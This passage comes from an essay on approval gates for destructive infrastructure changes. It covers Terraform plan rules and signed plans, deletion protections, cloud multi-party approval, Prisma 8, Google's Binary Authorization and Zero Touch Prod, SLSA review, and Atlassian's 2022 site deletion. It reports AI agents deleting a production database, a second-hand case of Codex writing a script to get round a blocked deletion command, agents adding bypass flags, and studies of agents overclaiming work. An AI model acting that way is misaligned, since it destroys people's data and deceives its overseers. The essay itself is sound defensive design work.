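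The list names the resource types that may pass, in keeping with Saltzer and Schroeder's preference for permission over exclusion. If the shop adopts a new kind of storage and nobody updates the rule, the rule will hold deletions of that storage. The rule also holds database updates, because an update can turn off deletion protection or shorten how long AWS keeps backups, and either change makes a later deletion worse.

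Other published rules require human review for different sets of changes. An example from Spacelift, which sells a service for running Terraform, requires a person to review every update and deletion. In Ines's plan, that would be 15 of the 16 resources, which risks approval fatigue.

Open Policy Agent is a tool that evaluates rules like these, and its tutorial *Terraform Testing* includes an example. The example rule scores the whole plan and authorises it automatically if the score is below 30 and the plan doesn't change access permissions. Deleting a server adds 10 points, so Ines's plan to delete six would score 60 and be held. Deleting the database would add nothing, because the rule doesn't score databases. If the old service had run on two servers, the plan would have scored 20, and the database deletion would have been authorised automatically.

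The tutorial leaves out databases because it is meant to cover only servers and the groups that manage them. Even if databases were included, a requester could keep each plan's total under the limit by splitting one plan into several. A rule that checks each resource separately avoids this problem. The tutorial also holds changes to access permissions for approval, and the shop's rule should do the same, because creating a new permission can be more dangerous than deleting a server.

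The shop's rule has other gaps. A server on the routine list may hold the only copy of a file. Terraform can also run "actions" during an apply, such as calling an AWS function, and that function might delete data without a deletion appearing under `resource_changes`. The shop should hold plans that trigger such actions until somebody has read them.

### Why Priya signs the saved plan

If Priya approves Ines's commit instead of the plan, Terraform will make a new plan when it runs, using whatever state it has at that moment. Grigorev made essentially this mistake when he agreed to a command whose effect had changed with the state file. In the gate formula, $H(c)$ should therefore be the hash of the saved plan.

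The deployment system can save the plan, print it for the rule and for Priya, and apply it with three commands:

```
terraform plan -out=tfplan
terraform show -json tfplan
terraform apply tfplan
```

According to HashiCorp's *Running Terraform in automation*, the saved plan file contains a full copy of the configuration, state and variables, so its hash covers all of them. The file may also refer to other files by path, so HashiCorp recommends archiving the whole working directory after planning and restoring it before applying. The hash Priya signs should cover that archive too, or an agent could swap one of the other files after she approves.

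Terraform doesn't check for Priya's signature. It applies a saved plan without a prompt because, according to HashiCorp's *terraform apply command*, passing the file counts as approval. Anyone with the file and suitable credentials can therefore apply it. The deployment system has to check for the signature, and only that system should have credentials to change production. The agent can still prepare plans with read-only credentials. If someone leaves out the file and adds `-auto-approve`, Terraform makes a new plan and applies it immediately, including any deletions.

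If the infrastructure changes between Priya's approval and the apply, the result depends on how it changes. Terraform gives each version of the state a serial number, and a saved plan records the number it started from. According to a reply in kansberry's *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, that number must still match the current state's when somebody applies the plan. Suppose Priya approves a plan based on version 57 at 10:00, and applying a colleague's plan produces version 58 at 11:00. At noon, Terraform refuses to apply the first plan because it is stale. Ines has to make a new one, and Priya has to approve it even if it lists the same actions.

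If the colleague makes a change through AWS's website, however, the state file stays at version 57. Suppose he starts an urgent export of sales data on one of the old recommendation servers. At noon the serial number still matches the one in the plan, so Terraform deletes the server and the export on it.

HashiCorp advises teams to stop people from changing infrastructure outside the pipeline and to approve plans promptly. The deployment system can also make a second plan just before applying the approved one and stop if the two differ. Terraform has no command for comparing plans, but a reply in *Showing what has changed on stale plan* suggests printing both as text and comparing the text. This would catch a changed setting but not the export, because Terraform doesn't track what a server is doing. Priya's approval should therefore still expire within hours.

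### Who can remove each protection

The pipeline's rule doesn't stop an agent that finds an AWS password from deleting the database directly. Several other protections might, and they differ mainly in who can remove them. The table lists them from easiest to hardest to remove.

| Protection | Who can remove it | What it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| `prevent_destroy` in the configuration | Anyone who can edit the file, including the agent | Terraform plans that delete the resource, as long as its block remains |
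| Deletion protection on the database | Anyone who can change the database's settings | Deletion of the database with any tool |
| A policy held by another team | That team | Whatever the policy forbids, in plans that go through the team's service |
| Second-person approval in AWS or Azure | Nobody alone, if the company has set it up properly | A short list of operations, mostly on backups |

Setting `prevent_destroy` on the order database would have made Terraform reject Ines's plan, because the rule also covers replacements. The rule makes `terraform destroy` fail too, so it would probably have saved Grigorev's database. But Terraform doesn't record the rule in its state. Deleting the whole block from the configuration also removes the rule, and Terraform then deletes the database. The protection is missing in the most common case, when someone removes a resource they think nobody needs.

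The error message, as quoted by Spacelift, is also unhelpful when an agent reads it, because it recommends turning off `prevent_destroy` or narrowing the plan. Railway's command-line tool has a similar flaw.

Deletion protection is stronger because AWS enforces it, whichever tool sends the request. Azure's delete locks work the same way, according to KodeKloud, a training company. Grigorev turned on both `prevent_destroy` and AWS's deletion protection after the incident, though he acknowledges that someone can still remove them from the command line. An agent with permission to change the database's settings can still delete the database, but needs two commands instead of one. The protection is most useful if the agent's role can't turn it off, or if a rule like the shop's holds that change for approval.

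A policy controlled by another team takes the decision away from the requester. HashiCorp's *Defining OPA Policies* says that HCP Terraform, the company's hosted service, evaluates policies on its own servers and can apply them to every project. If the shop keeps its rule there and only the platform team can edit it, Ines's agent can't add `aws_db_instance` to the routine types. This meets the fourth condition for a gate, but it meets the first only if nobody can reach production without going through HCP Terraform.

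### What second-person approval in the cloud covers

Some cloud services can themselves require a second person's approval, but at present this mostly protects backups and security settings rather than databases.

AWS (2025) launched its version, called multi-party approval, in June 2025 for vaults that store backups. It was meant to let a company recover its backups from a clean account if an attacker had taken over the original. In May 2026, the operations listed in AWS's *What is Multi-party approval?* were access to those vaults, the import of root certificates for payment keys, and changes to which team approves each of these. Deleting a database wasn't on the list, so the feature would not have stopped the deletion at DataTalks.Club, though a separate vault could have held a backup that Grigorev knew how to reach.

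AWS's feature is a proper gate where it applies. In April, AWS (2026) announced that a request to import a root certificate needs two or more approvers, even if the requester already has the necessary permissions. Until February, an administrator could reset an approver's login and vote in that person's name. AWS (2026) now requires approvers to enter a six-digit code from their email within ten minutes. This helps against an agent with administrator access, unless the agent can also read the approver's email.

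Microsoft's *About Multi-user authorization using Resource Guard* describes Azure's equivalent, which also applies to backup vaults. It always covers turning off soft delete and removing the protection itself. A company can also have it cover deleting backup data, shortening how long Azure keeps that data, and a few other operations. Microsoft excludes anything done directly to the data source, so an agent could still delete the live database, but it would have trouble destroying the backups as well. That would have been a much better outcome for Grigorev.

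Azure's approval is less specific than a signature on a plan. A security administrator temporarily gives the backup administrator a role that permits the protected operations, and the backup administrator can carry out any of them while the role lasts. The security administrator is therefore approving access, as in one reading of Amazon's rule on peer review, and this fails the third condition. Microsoft also warns companies not to grant a broader role by mistake, since some roles allow the holder to delete the guard.

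The newest example, *Multi-party Approval (General availability)* (2026) from the data-analysis host Snowflake, follows much the same pattern. The protected operations it lists include changing data retention settings, granting administrative roles and disabling multi-factor authentication. The announcement doesn't mention deleting a database.

Starting with backups makes some sense, because people rarely need to delete them in a hurry. Teams create and delete test databases all day, often through scripts, and AWS advises against multi-party approval for operations that have to run immediately. But a company that wants a second person to approve the deletion of a live database in AWS or Azure still has to build that gate in its own pipeline.

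### Removing the destructive command

By contrast, the database tool company Prisma announced in July 2026 that version 8 of its main tool has no command that wipes a database. In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, Madden (2026) argues that warnings don't work on agents, especially when the error message names the option that bypasses the warning. Older versions of the tool even suggested the command to reset a database when they couldn't reconcile it with its expected structure.

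Developers using Prisma 8 describe the database structure they want in a file called a contract, and Prisma works out the changes, much as Terraform does. The command `db update` stops if a change would destroy data and lists the operations that would do so. The `-y` option accepts only the operations in the current plan, whereas the old `--accept-data-loss` option accepted whatever the command turned out to destroy. Prisma also labels each operation in a migration (a saved set of database changes), and one label is "destructive". A team could use that label to build a rule like the shop's.

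Even with the list, the agent can add the `-y` confirmation itself. Madden points out that somebody would have to empty the contract before Prisma could empty the database, and that a reviewer could see this. But unless the team requires a review, an agent working alone can delete a table from the contract and then run `db update -y`.

Prisma 8 also stores a marker in each database that records which version of the contract the database matches. A migration runs only if the database is at the version the migration starts from. Keeping this record in the database seems safer than keeping it in a file that an agent can overwrite. Contrary to Madden's claim, the marker doesn't always stop a migration sent to the wrong database. If the test and production databases are at the same version, the marker will match in both.

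Removing a dangerous command is still worthwhile. It takes no reviewer time, works at any hour, and helps people who have no colleague to ask. It probably prevents more accidents than a confirmation would, since the agent never sees a message suggesting the command. But it only affects one tool. Among the failures that prompted the redesign, Madden lists an RDS database deleted along with its snapshots, as happened to Grigorev, but Prisma 8 couldn't have prevented a deletion made through Terraform. Removing `terraform destroy` from Terraform wouldn't solve the problem either, because deleting a block from the configuration has the same effect.

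Madden concedes that no tool can restrain a process that holds the database's password. Grigorev told Rootly he had seen a post in which the coding agent Codex was blocked from using a deletion command and wrote a Python script that did the same thing. The story is second-hand, but such a script would not be difficult to write.

Prisma plans to address this with a service that runs migrations remotely on databases it hosts, so that neither the developer nor the agent needs the password. The service would back up the database immediately before each migration. It would also give Prisma a good place to enforce rules, but Madden doesn't say whether it will require a second person's approval. Without that approval, an agent with a token for the service could still request a migration that drops the orders table.

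## Google: checking approval at the moment software runs

Prisma's plan would keep the database password away from whoever requests a migration. Google has done something similar for years with the programs it runs. A program gets its credentials only when it starts, and only if Google can trace it to source code that meets Google's rules, which normally require review by a second engineer.

Google runs its services on Borg, software that starts programs and spreads them across many thousands of machines. Lees and Chuvakin (2025), in *How Google Does It*, write that Borg launches more than 4 billion containers a week. A container is a package that holds a program and the files it needs. Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB) checks approval when software runs. Google (2019) lists protection against insiders as BAB's main benefit, meaning employees who misuse their access or attackers who have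 stolen it. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, applies the check to any "employee or service" and does not mention AI agents.

### From reviewed source to a running job

Suppose the online shop ran its programs on Borg, and Ines's agent wrote a program that deletes abandoned shopping baskets every night. The program would go through five steps.

1. An engineer other than the author reviews and approves the code, and the owners of the service approve the change to it.
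2. The build system turns the code into a program, in an isolated environment that the shop's developers can't alter. It also issues provenance, a signed certificate that lists the source code, the build settings and the hash of the finished program.
3. Somebody responsible for the service asks Borg to run the program under a service identity, an account for software that determines which data the program can read or delete.
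4. Borg's central controller, Borg Prime, asks BAB whether the program and its settings meet the policy for that identity.
5. If they do, Borg Prime issues the certificate that the program needs to identify itself to other services, and the job starts.

By default, the policy requires that Google can trace the program to readable source code, that the code is in the proper place in the company's repository, and that the settings went through the same review as the code. Settings need review because, for example, if the basket program has a setting for how old a basket must be before the program deletes it, changing that from 30 days to 0 would delete every basket in the shop without any change to the code.

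BAB satisfies the third condition for a gate because a program that the agent edits after review no longer matches the provenance. It satisfies the fourth because changing a policy is a code change that needs review. Whether it satisfies the second depends on the code review in the first step. If the repository recorded the agent as the author and Ines as the reviewer, BAB would presumably accept the result.

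A gate fails if the requester can control the keys that sign its evidence or the machine that checks it.

### When the evidence is missing

Borg doesn't start a program that has no provenance or was built from code outside the repository. Lees and Chuvakin write that the deployment stays blocked until it complies. Neither the requester's permissions nor a retry overrides the block.

Google lets a service opt out of the blocking check in rare cases, if it has a good enough justification. Services without sensitive data may have a looser policy or none. Google uses other controls for machine-learning experiments and rapid data analysis, where waiting for a reviewer would be impractical. Google acknowledges, in its account of how it protects production services, that some programs will always run without BAB. It confines those that also lack a sandbox (an environment that restricts what a program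 can do) to separate development machines.

BAB also re-examines running jobs at least once a day, because a policy may have changed after a job started. If a job no longer complies, BAB notifies the service's owners, who have to deal with it themselves. Lees and Chuvakin report that Google began with this kind of monitoring and found that its operations staff spent more time fixing problems than preventing them. For new projects, Google now usually blocks non-compliant programs from the start.

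### Routes that a pipeline check leaves open

A deployment approval on GitHub or GitLab holds a job in the pipeline. If Ines can also log in to the shop's servers, her agent can build the program on her laptop and start it on the servers without going through the pipeline. The shop could take away her login, but it would also have to find every old build server and forgotten script that can start a program.

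Checking at Borg Prime covers all of those routes, because no job can start on Borg without going through it. For starting programs, this check closely matches Anderson's reference monitor. It also catches late substitutions, because the hash no longer matches if somebody replaces the approved program in storage, even an hour before it runs.

But BAB checks only what is about to run. In their talk *Zero Touch Prod*, Google engineers Czapiński and Wolafka (2019) point out that an engineer could still shut a service down or return it to an old version with a known security flaw. The old version passes because somebody reviewed it, and shutting a service down or deleting files by hand doesn't start a program for BAB to check.

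### Commands that wait for a second person

Google controls changes to production through Zero Touch Prod, which its engineers describe in *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* by Adkins, Beyer and colleagues (2020). Every change must be made by automation, checked by software beforehand, or made through an audited emergency mechanism. Engineers send each command to a proxy, a program that either runs it for them or rejects it, instead of logging in to a server and typing the command there.

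In the book's main example, an engineer wants to stop a job on Borg. The proxy logs the request and checks that the engineer belongs to the `admin` group. It then waits for someone in a second group, `admin-leads`, to approve the command before running it and returning the output. Google configured the servers behind the proxy to refuse administrative commands from anywhere else except in emergencies, so they would reject commands from an agent that tried to bypass the proxy. The proxy handles people and automated clients the same way, and it passes on the caller's identity instead of giving the caller its own permissions.

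Google calls the second person's approval multi-party authorization. The example doesn't show what happens when one engineer belongs to both groups. By Google's definition, that engineer would still need someone else's approval, but a company that copies the design should test this.

The proxy's rules can let harmless commands run immediately, such as one that lists how much memory a service uses. Commands that delete data or shut down a service wait for approval. Having fewer requests to review helps prevent approval fatigue.

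Google also uses multi-party authorization to grant temporary access, typically for less than a day. As with Amazon's peer review for access, the approver doesn't see the commands run afterward. In *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter of the same book, Barrett, Joyner and colleagues recommend approving specific operations where possible, because the approver can be much more confident about what they are allowing. Google says the proxies have largely eliminated the need for temporary access.

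Barrett and colleagues also warn that an engineer may not dare to refuse approval to a manager or to someone standing over their desk. They suggest letting approvers refer doubtful requests to a security team afterwards, or having an independent person audit some of the approvals. Agents don't remove this pressure, since an agent's request may carry the name of a senior engineer who is waiting for the result.

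For very risky operations, the chapter describes a further check in which the requester acknowledges the request on a secured phone. This is only a confirmation and, according to the chapter, doesn't by itself protect against insiders. It would still be a good defence against an agent on the requester's computer, provided the agent can't operate the phone.

### Where the 13 per cent comes from

Google estimates that Zero Touch Prod could have prevented or mitigated about 13 per cent of its outages. According to Czapiński and Wolafka, Google set criteria for identifying outages that such tools could have affected. It then applied the criteria to a "statistically relevant" set of postmortems, the reports engineers write after an outage, and extrapolated the result to all postmortems.

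It isn't entirely clear what the 13 per cent is a share of. The book refers to "all Google-evaluated outages" and the talk to "all outages in scope", which could be a smaller group. Neither gives the criteria, the sample size or a margin of error. The people classifying the outages also knew how each one had happened, which makes it easier to imagine a tool that would have prevented it.

The estimate covers much more than approvals, because Zero Touch Prod also includes software that blocks attempts to stop a service while customers are using it, and limits on how many machines can restart at once. A second person's approval might account for most of the 13 per cent or very little of it. The speakers say the savings were significantly higher than the cost of adopting the tools, but give no amounts.

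They also offer a calculation to explain why Google wanted fewer people with direct access. If each of $n$ people has a probability $p$ of making a mistake that causes a major outage, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one outage is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If $p$ is 0.1 per cent, which is only an assumption, a team of 14 has a 1.4 per cent chance of an outage, and a hundred such teams have a 75 per cent chance. Whatever the error rate, the chance rises with the number of engineers. If each of those 1,400 engineers also ran an agent with the same access and error rate, the chance would rise to 94 per cent.

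### Emergency access

Every gate described so far depends on other software, which can fail. If the approval service is down, nobody can approve the command that would repair it. Google therefore provides emergency access, and the book and the company's documentation are unusually specific about the rules for using it.

Barrett and colleagues advise restricting emergency access to the site reliability engineers, who keep services running. If the company's network access controls fail, they want the bypass to work only from "panic rooms", which have extra physical security. They also advise the company to monitor every use and the teams responsible for production to test the mechanism regularly.

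The table shows how Google applies this to different kinds of access.

| Emergency access | Who may use it | What Google logs | Who learns of it or reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a program that BAB would block | A developer who gives a justification | The job, a reference to a snapshot of the code, and the justification | The central security team and the team that owns the service identity |
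| Temporary membership of a production role | An eligible engineer, after another person approves | The grant and the actions taken under it | Periodic audits; for the most critical services, a security team checks every grant |
| Direct login to a machine | A site reliability engineer, after another person approves | A full transcript | Not specified |
| Direct login when Google is locked out of its own systems | One person alone, with special keys | A full transcript | Not specified |

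For its most critical services, such as those that manage identities, Google requires a second person's approval even in an emergency. The exception is a lockout, for which Google keeps keys offline on tamper-resistant hardware. If the approval service fails, Czapiński and Wolafka suggest first contacting the engineers who run it. If that doesn't work, an engineer can ask to act alone and give a reason, and this request should alert the security staff.

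At Google, two groups review emergency access after it has been used. Teammates may go through the past week's emergency access at their weekly meeting. They know the work, so they can tell when a colleague has repeatedly opened a system without needing to. A central team looks for break-ins, which may appear as only one or two odd actions in each of several teams.

Their reviews depend on the quality of the logs. A record that an engineer opened a session doesn't show what they did in it, and even a full transcript can be hard to follow. Barrett and colleagues prefer a justification that cites a ticket or an incident, because software can check that the incident exists and matches the action. They also treat frequent emergency access as a sign that the normal tools lack something, and warn that reviews can become "rubber stamps" if nobody takes them seriously.

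### Should an agent be able to invoke it?

Google's documents don't discuss emergency access for agents, but an agent should probably never be able to use it alone. Much of the protection comes from engineers knowing that colleagues will ask them to explain afterwards and that the company may discipline them. This discourages them from using emergency access for convenience, but there is little reason to expect it to restrain an agent. A later review also can't restore a database that an agent has deleted.

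An agent can also easily write the required justification. If BAB's error message mentioned the emergency flag, an agent trying to finish a task might well add it, as with Railway's `--yes` option.

The best argument for letting agents use emergency access is speed, since an agent could find and fix a fault at night before the on-call engineer has opened a laptop. A company can get most of that benefit by approving a few reversible repairs in advance, such as restarting a server or returning to the previous version of the software, and having software check the conditions for these repairs and limit how often they run. Under Zero Touch Prod, such repairs are ordinary automated changes and don't need emergency access.

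For anything else, the agent can prepare the command and alert the engineer on call. Where the company requires a second person even in emergencies, the agent can also submit the approval request, as long as the approval covers only that command. An engineer who bypasses the gate should use credentials the agent can't access.

### Two-party review in the SLSA specification

Google contributed the main ideas of BAB to Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), an open specification for proving how software was made. Version 1.2 (SLSA, 2025), released in November 2025, added rules for how organisations write and review source code. Its *Source* track defines four levels, the highest of which requires two "trusted persons" to agree to every change to a protected branch before it is merged.

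The two people who must agree to a change can be the person who uploads it and a reviewer, or two reviewers. Both must agree to the final version, so edits made during the review need approval too. An approval for one branch doesn't carry over to another, except for well-understood automatic merges.

The requirement doesn't mention AI agents, but it defines a trusted person as a human whom the organisation has authorised. An agent therefore can't be one of the two trusted people, and an approval from Copilot wouldn't count. Suppose Alice's agent uses the account `billing-bot` to upload its script to delete a column, and Alice approves it. Only one trusted person has agreed, so the change correctly fails the requirement, even if the platform has no record that Alice instructed the agent.

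Read literally, the rule is stricter than it needs to be when Bob is the only reviewer. Alice and Bob have both judged the change, but Alice would also have to approve it because `billing-bot` uploaded it. Her approval is little extra work, and requiring it is worthwhile because the rule then doesn't depend on tracing who wrote the prompt.

SLSA lets an organisation permanently exempt a "trusted robot" from two-party review, and this exception is the weak point. SLSA's examples are Dependabot, which updates outside software, and bots that move code between repositories. A trusted robot must act only in defined contexts, and no single person may be able to influence its identity or code. A general coding agent arguably fails this test, because one person can change its behaviour with a new instruction. But SLSA mentions the robot's "codebase" and not its prompts, so a company could claim the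 exception for an agent whose software is fixed.

The TODO Group (2026) described one attempt to fill this gap, a demonstration that builds on SLSA to record how people and AI produced a piece of software. It requires a chosen number of human approvals and prevents self-merging. It also keeps the agent's standing instructions in a versioned file, so reviewers can see when somebody changes them.

### June 2025: the program was already running

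On 12 June 2025, a change to data disrupted Google Cloud around the world. The failure was in Service Control, which checks whether requests to Google's programming interfaces are authorised and within each customer's usage quota.

According to Google's report, quoted by Willison, Google added a new quota check to Service Control on 29 May and released it region by region. The release went smoothly because the faulty code ran only when a certain kind of policy data was present. At about 10:45 Pacific time on 12 June, a policy change with unintended blank fields went into the database, which copied it worldwide within seconds. Service Control read the blank fields in each region and crashed.

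According to Google's first timeline, reproduced in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* (2025), the outage lasted three hours, and every region but one recovered after about two. Cyber Security News puts the disruption at up to seven hours, possibly because some services took longer to recover.

BAB would not have blocked anything that morning, because the faulty program had been running for up to two weeks, had presumably passed BAB's checks, and was not restarted by the policy change. BAB covers settings supplied when a job starts, but not the data that the job reads later. An agent that can write to a table of such data can therefore change what an approved program does without submitting code. In the gate formula, the change $c$ has to include this kind of data.

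Google's report doesn't say whether anybody reviewed the policy change. A reviewer might have noticed the blank fields, but software that rejects blank fields would have been more reliable, and copying the data to one region first would have limited the damage. Both measures fit the principles of Zero Touch Prod, which Google had been promoting for about six years. Google itself emphasised that the new code lacked error handling and a feature flag, a switch for turning on a feature gradually. According to the report, as quoted in ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*, Google would have caught the problem in staging if the code had had a flag.

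According to Cyber Security News, one of Google's remedies was to make Service Control fail open, so that requests still go through if one of its checks breaks. That is sensible for a quota check, where the worst result is that some customers briefly use more than their share. An approval gate for deletions should instead block all deletions while its check is broken. Deletions can usually wait until somebody repairs the gate, and emergency access is available for the rare urgent one.

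## Atlassian: a deletion that passed review

In most of the cases so far, a change reached production without a second person's approval. At Atlassian in April 2022, engineers reviewed a script under the company's standard process, and the script then deleted 883 live sites.

Atlassian makes Jira, a tool for tracking tasks, and Confluence, a tool for shared documents. A site is the container for one customer's products. The script ran from 07:38 to 08:01 UTC on 5 April and cut off 775 customers, according to the review Atlassian (2022) published later that month. Atlassian restored the first of them on 8 April and the last by 18 April, so some went without their products for up to 14 days.

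Atlassian says customers lost at most the last five minutes of data before each deletion. For 57 customers, staff first restored some databases to an earlier point by mistake, then recovered the rest of the data. Press reports from the time mention about 400 affected customers, an early estimate Atlassian made after seeing that many of the sites were inactive, free or small.

### From an old app to 883 deleted sites

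In 2021, Atlassian finished building the functions of Insight, an app for tracking a company's assets, into Jira Service Management. That made the separate app redundant, so one team asked another to delete it wherever customers still had it installed. The second team needed the ID of each copy of the app, but the first team supplied the IDs of the customers' sites. Atlassian calls this a "communication gap" and doesn't explain how it arose.

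The script had two deletion modes, which Atlassian's chief technology officer, Sri Viswanath, described in an update that TechRadar (2022) quotes. "Mark for deletion" was for daily work and left the data recoverable, while "permanently delete" was for data that compliance rules required Atlassian to remove. iTnews' *Atlassian blames outage on miscommunication and "faulty script"* also quotes his statement that the script ran with "the wrong execution mode and the wrong list of IDs". The later review doesn't mention the mode, so it isn't clear whether the script set it or the person who ran the script chose it. The recoverable mode would presumably still have taken the sites offline, but probably for much less time.

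The API could still have stopped the deletion, but it accepted both app and site IDs without checking that the caller had sent the right kind. It deleted whichever one the ID identified, and gave no warning before deleting a whole site.

### What the peer review checked

The reviewers looked at which part of the API the script called and how. Engineers had used the script before, so those calls probably contained few errors. The reviewers did not check whether the IDs belonged to apps or to sites.

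A gate that met all four conditions would still have let the script through. A signature on the script's hash would have covered every ID, but a reader can't tell from an ID what it refers to. Even the number of items would have looked right, because deleting one app from each of 883 sites takes 883 IDs, and so does deleting the sites themselves.

Approval requests from AI agents often have the same fault. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that uninformative approval prompts were a factor in 31 of the 290 reports it examined. These prompts show a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, someone who approves `python3 setup.py` approves whatever that script contains.

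Atlassian's tests also missed the mistake. Engineers ran the script in staging, where none of the IDs existed. They then ran it in production on 30 sites, and it removed the app from each without side effects. But the IDs for those 30 sites dated from before the miscommunication and were the right kind, so the trial did not test the new list.

### The request the reviewers needed

A script with a list of IDs has no equivalent of a Terraform plan, so the deployment system has to build one by looking up every ID.

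Suppose the online shop now also hosts storefronts for other sellers, and Ines asks an agent to remove a discontinued chat widget from 800 of those storefronts. The agent collects the IDs from several exports. For 12 sellers, it copies the storefront's ID instead of the widget's. The table compares the request Priya would get from the agent with the one she would get from a system that had looked up the IDs.

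| | Written by the agent | Built by the deployment system |
|---|---|---|
| What the script deletes | "800 obsolete chat widgets", with a file of IDs such as `7f3a91c2` | 788 chat widgets and 12 storefronts, each with its name and seller |
| What goes with them | Nothing stated | 12 product catalogues, 12 order histories and the 12 sellers' contact details |
| Recent activity | "No longer in use" | No widget used for 90 days; all 12 storefronts took orders today |
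| Recoverability | "We have backups" | Permanent deletion; staff have only ever restored one storefront at a time |
| Trial | "Passed in staging" | No item from this list tried yet |

Priya could approve the first version in good faith, but she would see the problem in the top row of the second. The type of each item matters as much as its name, because "Harbour Books" could mean the seller's storefront or the widget on it.

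Software can catch this particular mistake before Priya sees the request at all, if the caller has to state what kind of thing it wants to delete:

```
delete(id="7f3a91c2")
delete(id="7f3a91c2", type="chat_widget")
```

The first line resembles what Atlassian's API accepted. The second lets the API reject any ID that belongs to a storefront. Priya still has to catch mistakes where the ID is of the right type, such as the ID of a widget that one seller uses every day.

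There is some evidence that a fuller request helps. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, still treats the idea that previewing an action's effects leads to better decisions as a hypothesis. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested a similar idea and found that simply giving reviewers the evidence accounted for most of the fall in unsafe approvals. Turning that evidence into a statement of the consequence was associated with a further fall and faster decisions, though the size of this extra benefit is very uncertain. One drawback is that reviewers who saw the consequence approved slightly fewer harmless requests than those who saw only a log.

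### Why a sample can miss the 12 storefronts

Few reviewers will read 800 names carefully, but they can check a sample. Google's *Criteria-based delete*, a design rule for APIs that delete items in bulk, requires the API to delete nothing unless the caller sets an option called `force`. Without it, the API must return a count of the items that would be deleted and a sample of their names. Google suggests a sample of about 100, enough to catch obvious mistakes.

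That would have exposed Atlassian's error, since every item on the list was wrong. It is less reliable for a list with a few bad items. If $w$ of $N$ items are wrong, the chance that a random sample of $n$ contains none of them is

$$\binom{N-w}{n}\Big/\binom{N}{n}$$

If 12 of 800 items are storefronts, a random sample of 100 has about a 20 per cent chance of missing all 12. Google also lets an API return the first matches instead of random ones, which could be worse if the list is sorted by age. The system should check the type and recent activity of all 800 items, put the exceptions at the top, and use a sample only for the rest.

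A team also has to make sure that the preview exists. Google Cloud's *Class PurgeDocumentsResponse (0.13.12)* describes a preview that returns up to 100 randomly chosen document names. But Google Cloud's *Method* warns that the call for deleting records of user activity does not yet support `force` and deletes the records permanently. An agent that expects a preview when it leaves out `force` could delete the data by mistake.

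### Deleting in stages

Atlassian's script deleted a site about every 1.6 seconds. The first customer filed a support ticket at 07:46, eight minutes after the script started. If the pace was steady, about 300 sites had been deleted by then and nearly 600 remained. Atlassian's monitoring raised no alarm because the deletions went through a standard workflow. Staff didn't connect the ticket with the script until 08:53.

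Once Ines has taken out the storefronts and switched to recoverable deletion, the deployment system could remove five widgets, wait a day, remove 50 more, wait again and then remove the rest. It should choose the trial items itself from the approved list. Otherwise the trial can use a different set of IDs from the full deletion, as Atlassian's run on 30 sites did. The pause should be long enough for someone to notice a problem and trace it. An hour would have been too short for Atlassian, which needed 67 minutes from the first ticket to trace its problem.

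Between stages, the system should check what was supposed to survive, such as whether the five storefronts still load and take orders. A check that only confirms the deletions would have passed at Atlassian. If the check fails, the system stops and the approval lapses. The agent shouldn't be able to write the check or report its result.

Working in stages limits the damage from a mistake that affects the whole list, but it is a poor way to find a few bad items. If Priya had missed the 12 storefronts, a first stage of five random items would have had only about a 7 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

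### Why the requester's summary is not enough

The agent's summary in the table can be misleading without being dishonest. The agent took "obsolete" and "no longer in use" from Ines, who was right about the widgets. But the summary describes what the requesters meant to delete, and Priya needs to know what the script will delete. Atlassian's first team presumably believed its list was a list of apps and would have described it that way. A person's summary can be as misleading as an agent's, because whoever makes such a mistake usually writes the description too.

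Agents can also misreport their own work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents in its tests left at least one required file unread in 67.9 per cent of runs. Depending on the model, between 59 and 96 per cent of these incomplete runs produced a misleading report, which either claimed a complete review or did not mention the unread files. An agent that reports having checked all 800 IDs may therefore have checked only some.

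Even an accurate report omits most of the work. Across 5,115 sessions, *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) found that agents' reports mentioned 9.4 per cent of the actions taken. A report as long as the log would be useless, but a short one can easily leave out 12 storefronts among 800 items. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a further problem, in which an agent does real work but claims a broader result than the work established. Readers may take "Passed in staging" as such a claim, since it implies that the deletion is safe in production.

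The evidence on pull requests is more favourable to agents. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) found a clear mismatch between description and code in only 1.7 per cent of 23,247 agent-written pull requests. The automated score used in the study caught 55 per cent of the mismatches that people had marked in a test sample, so the true rate may be higher. Of the 432 full or partial mismatches classified by hand, 22 per cent understated the scope of the change, the most worrying kind for a deletion. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) also finds that agents' descriptions generally fit their edits. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) finds that agents are better than people at describing single commits but worse at summarising a whole pull request, and approvers often rely on that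 summary.

These comparisons could all have missed Atlassian's mistake, because the script matched its stated purpose and the error was in what the IDs referred to. To catch such an error, the deployment system has to look up the IDs with its own read-only credentials, in the same records that the deletion will use. It can show the requester's reasons beside the results, clearly labelled as the requester's.

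If Ines's agent can rename a storefront "old test", that name is weak evidence for the lookup to use, and today's orders are much better. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* warns that reviewers could trust a confident but wrong summary too much, and recommends linking every claim to evidence and showing where evidence is missing. An ID the system can't identify should therefore appear as unknown and block the request. As with a Terraform plan, the system should repeat the lookup just before it acts.

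### Why restoration took two weeks

Atlassian could use its backups to restore a single site, or to restore all its customers into a new environment, but it had no automated way to restore hundreds of sites into databases that other customers were still using. Staff had to extract each customer's data from shared backups.

The first method created a new site for each deleted one, with new IDs. Many other systems had stored the old IDs, so staff had to update those records and sometimes coordinate with the makers of outside apps. The process had about 70 steps, mostly in sequence, and took about 48 hours per batch. After a week, about 40 per cent of the affected users had their service back, according to Atlassian's *Multiple sites showing down/under maintenance* (2022).

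Atlassian estimated that this method would take three weeks in all. On 9 April, engineers proposed a second method that restored the old records with their original IDs. It had just over 30 steps, many of which could run at the same time, and took about 12 hours per site. The first method restored 112 sites by 14 April, and the second restored the other 771 in the next four days.

The script had also deleted customers' contact details. Atlassian's support form required a valid site address, so most affected customers couldn't use it to report that their site was gone. An approver who had seen contact details listed for deletion might well have asked why removing an old app required deleting them.

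### What Atlassian changed

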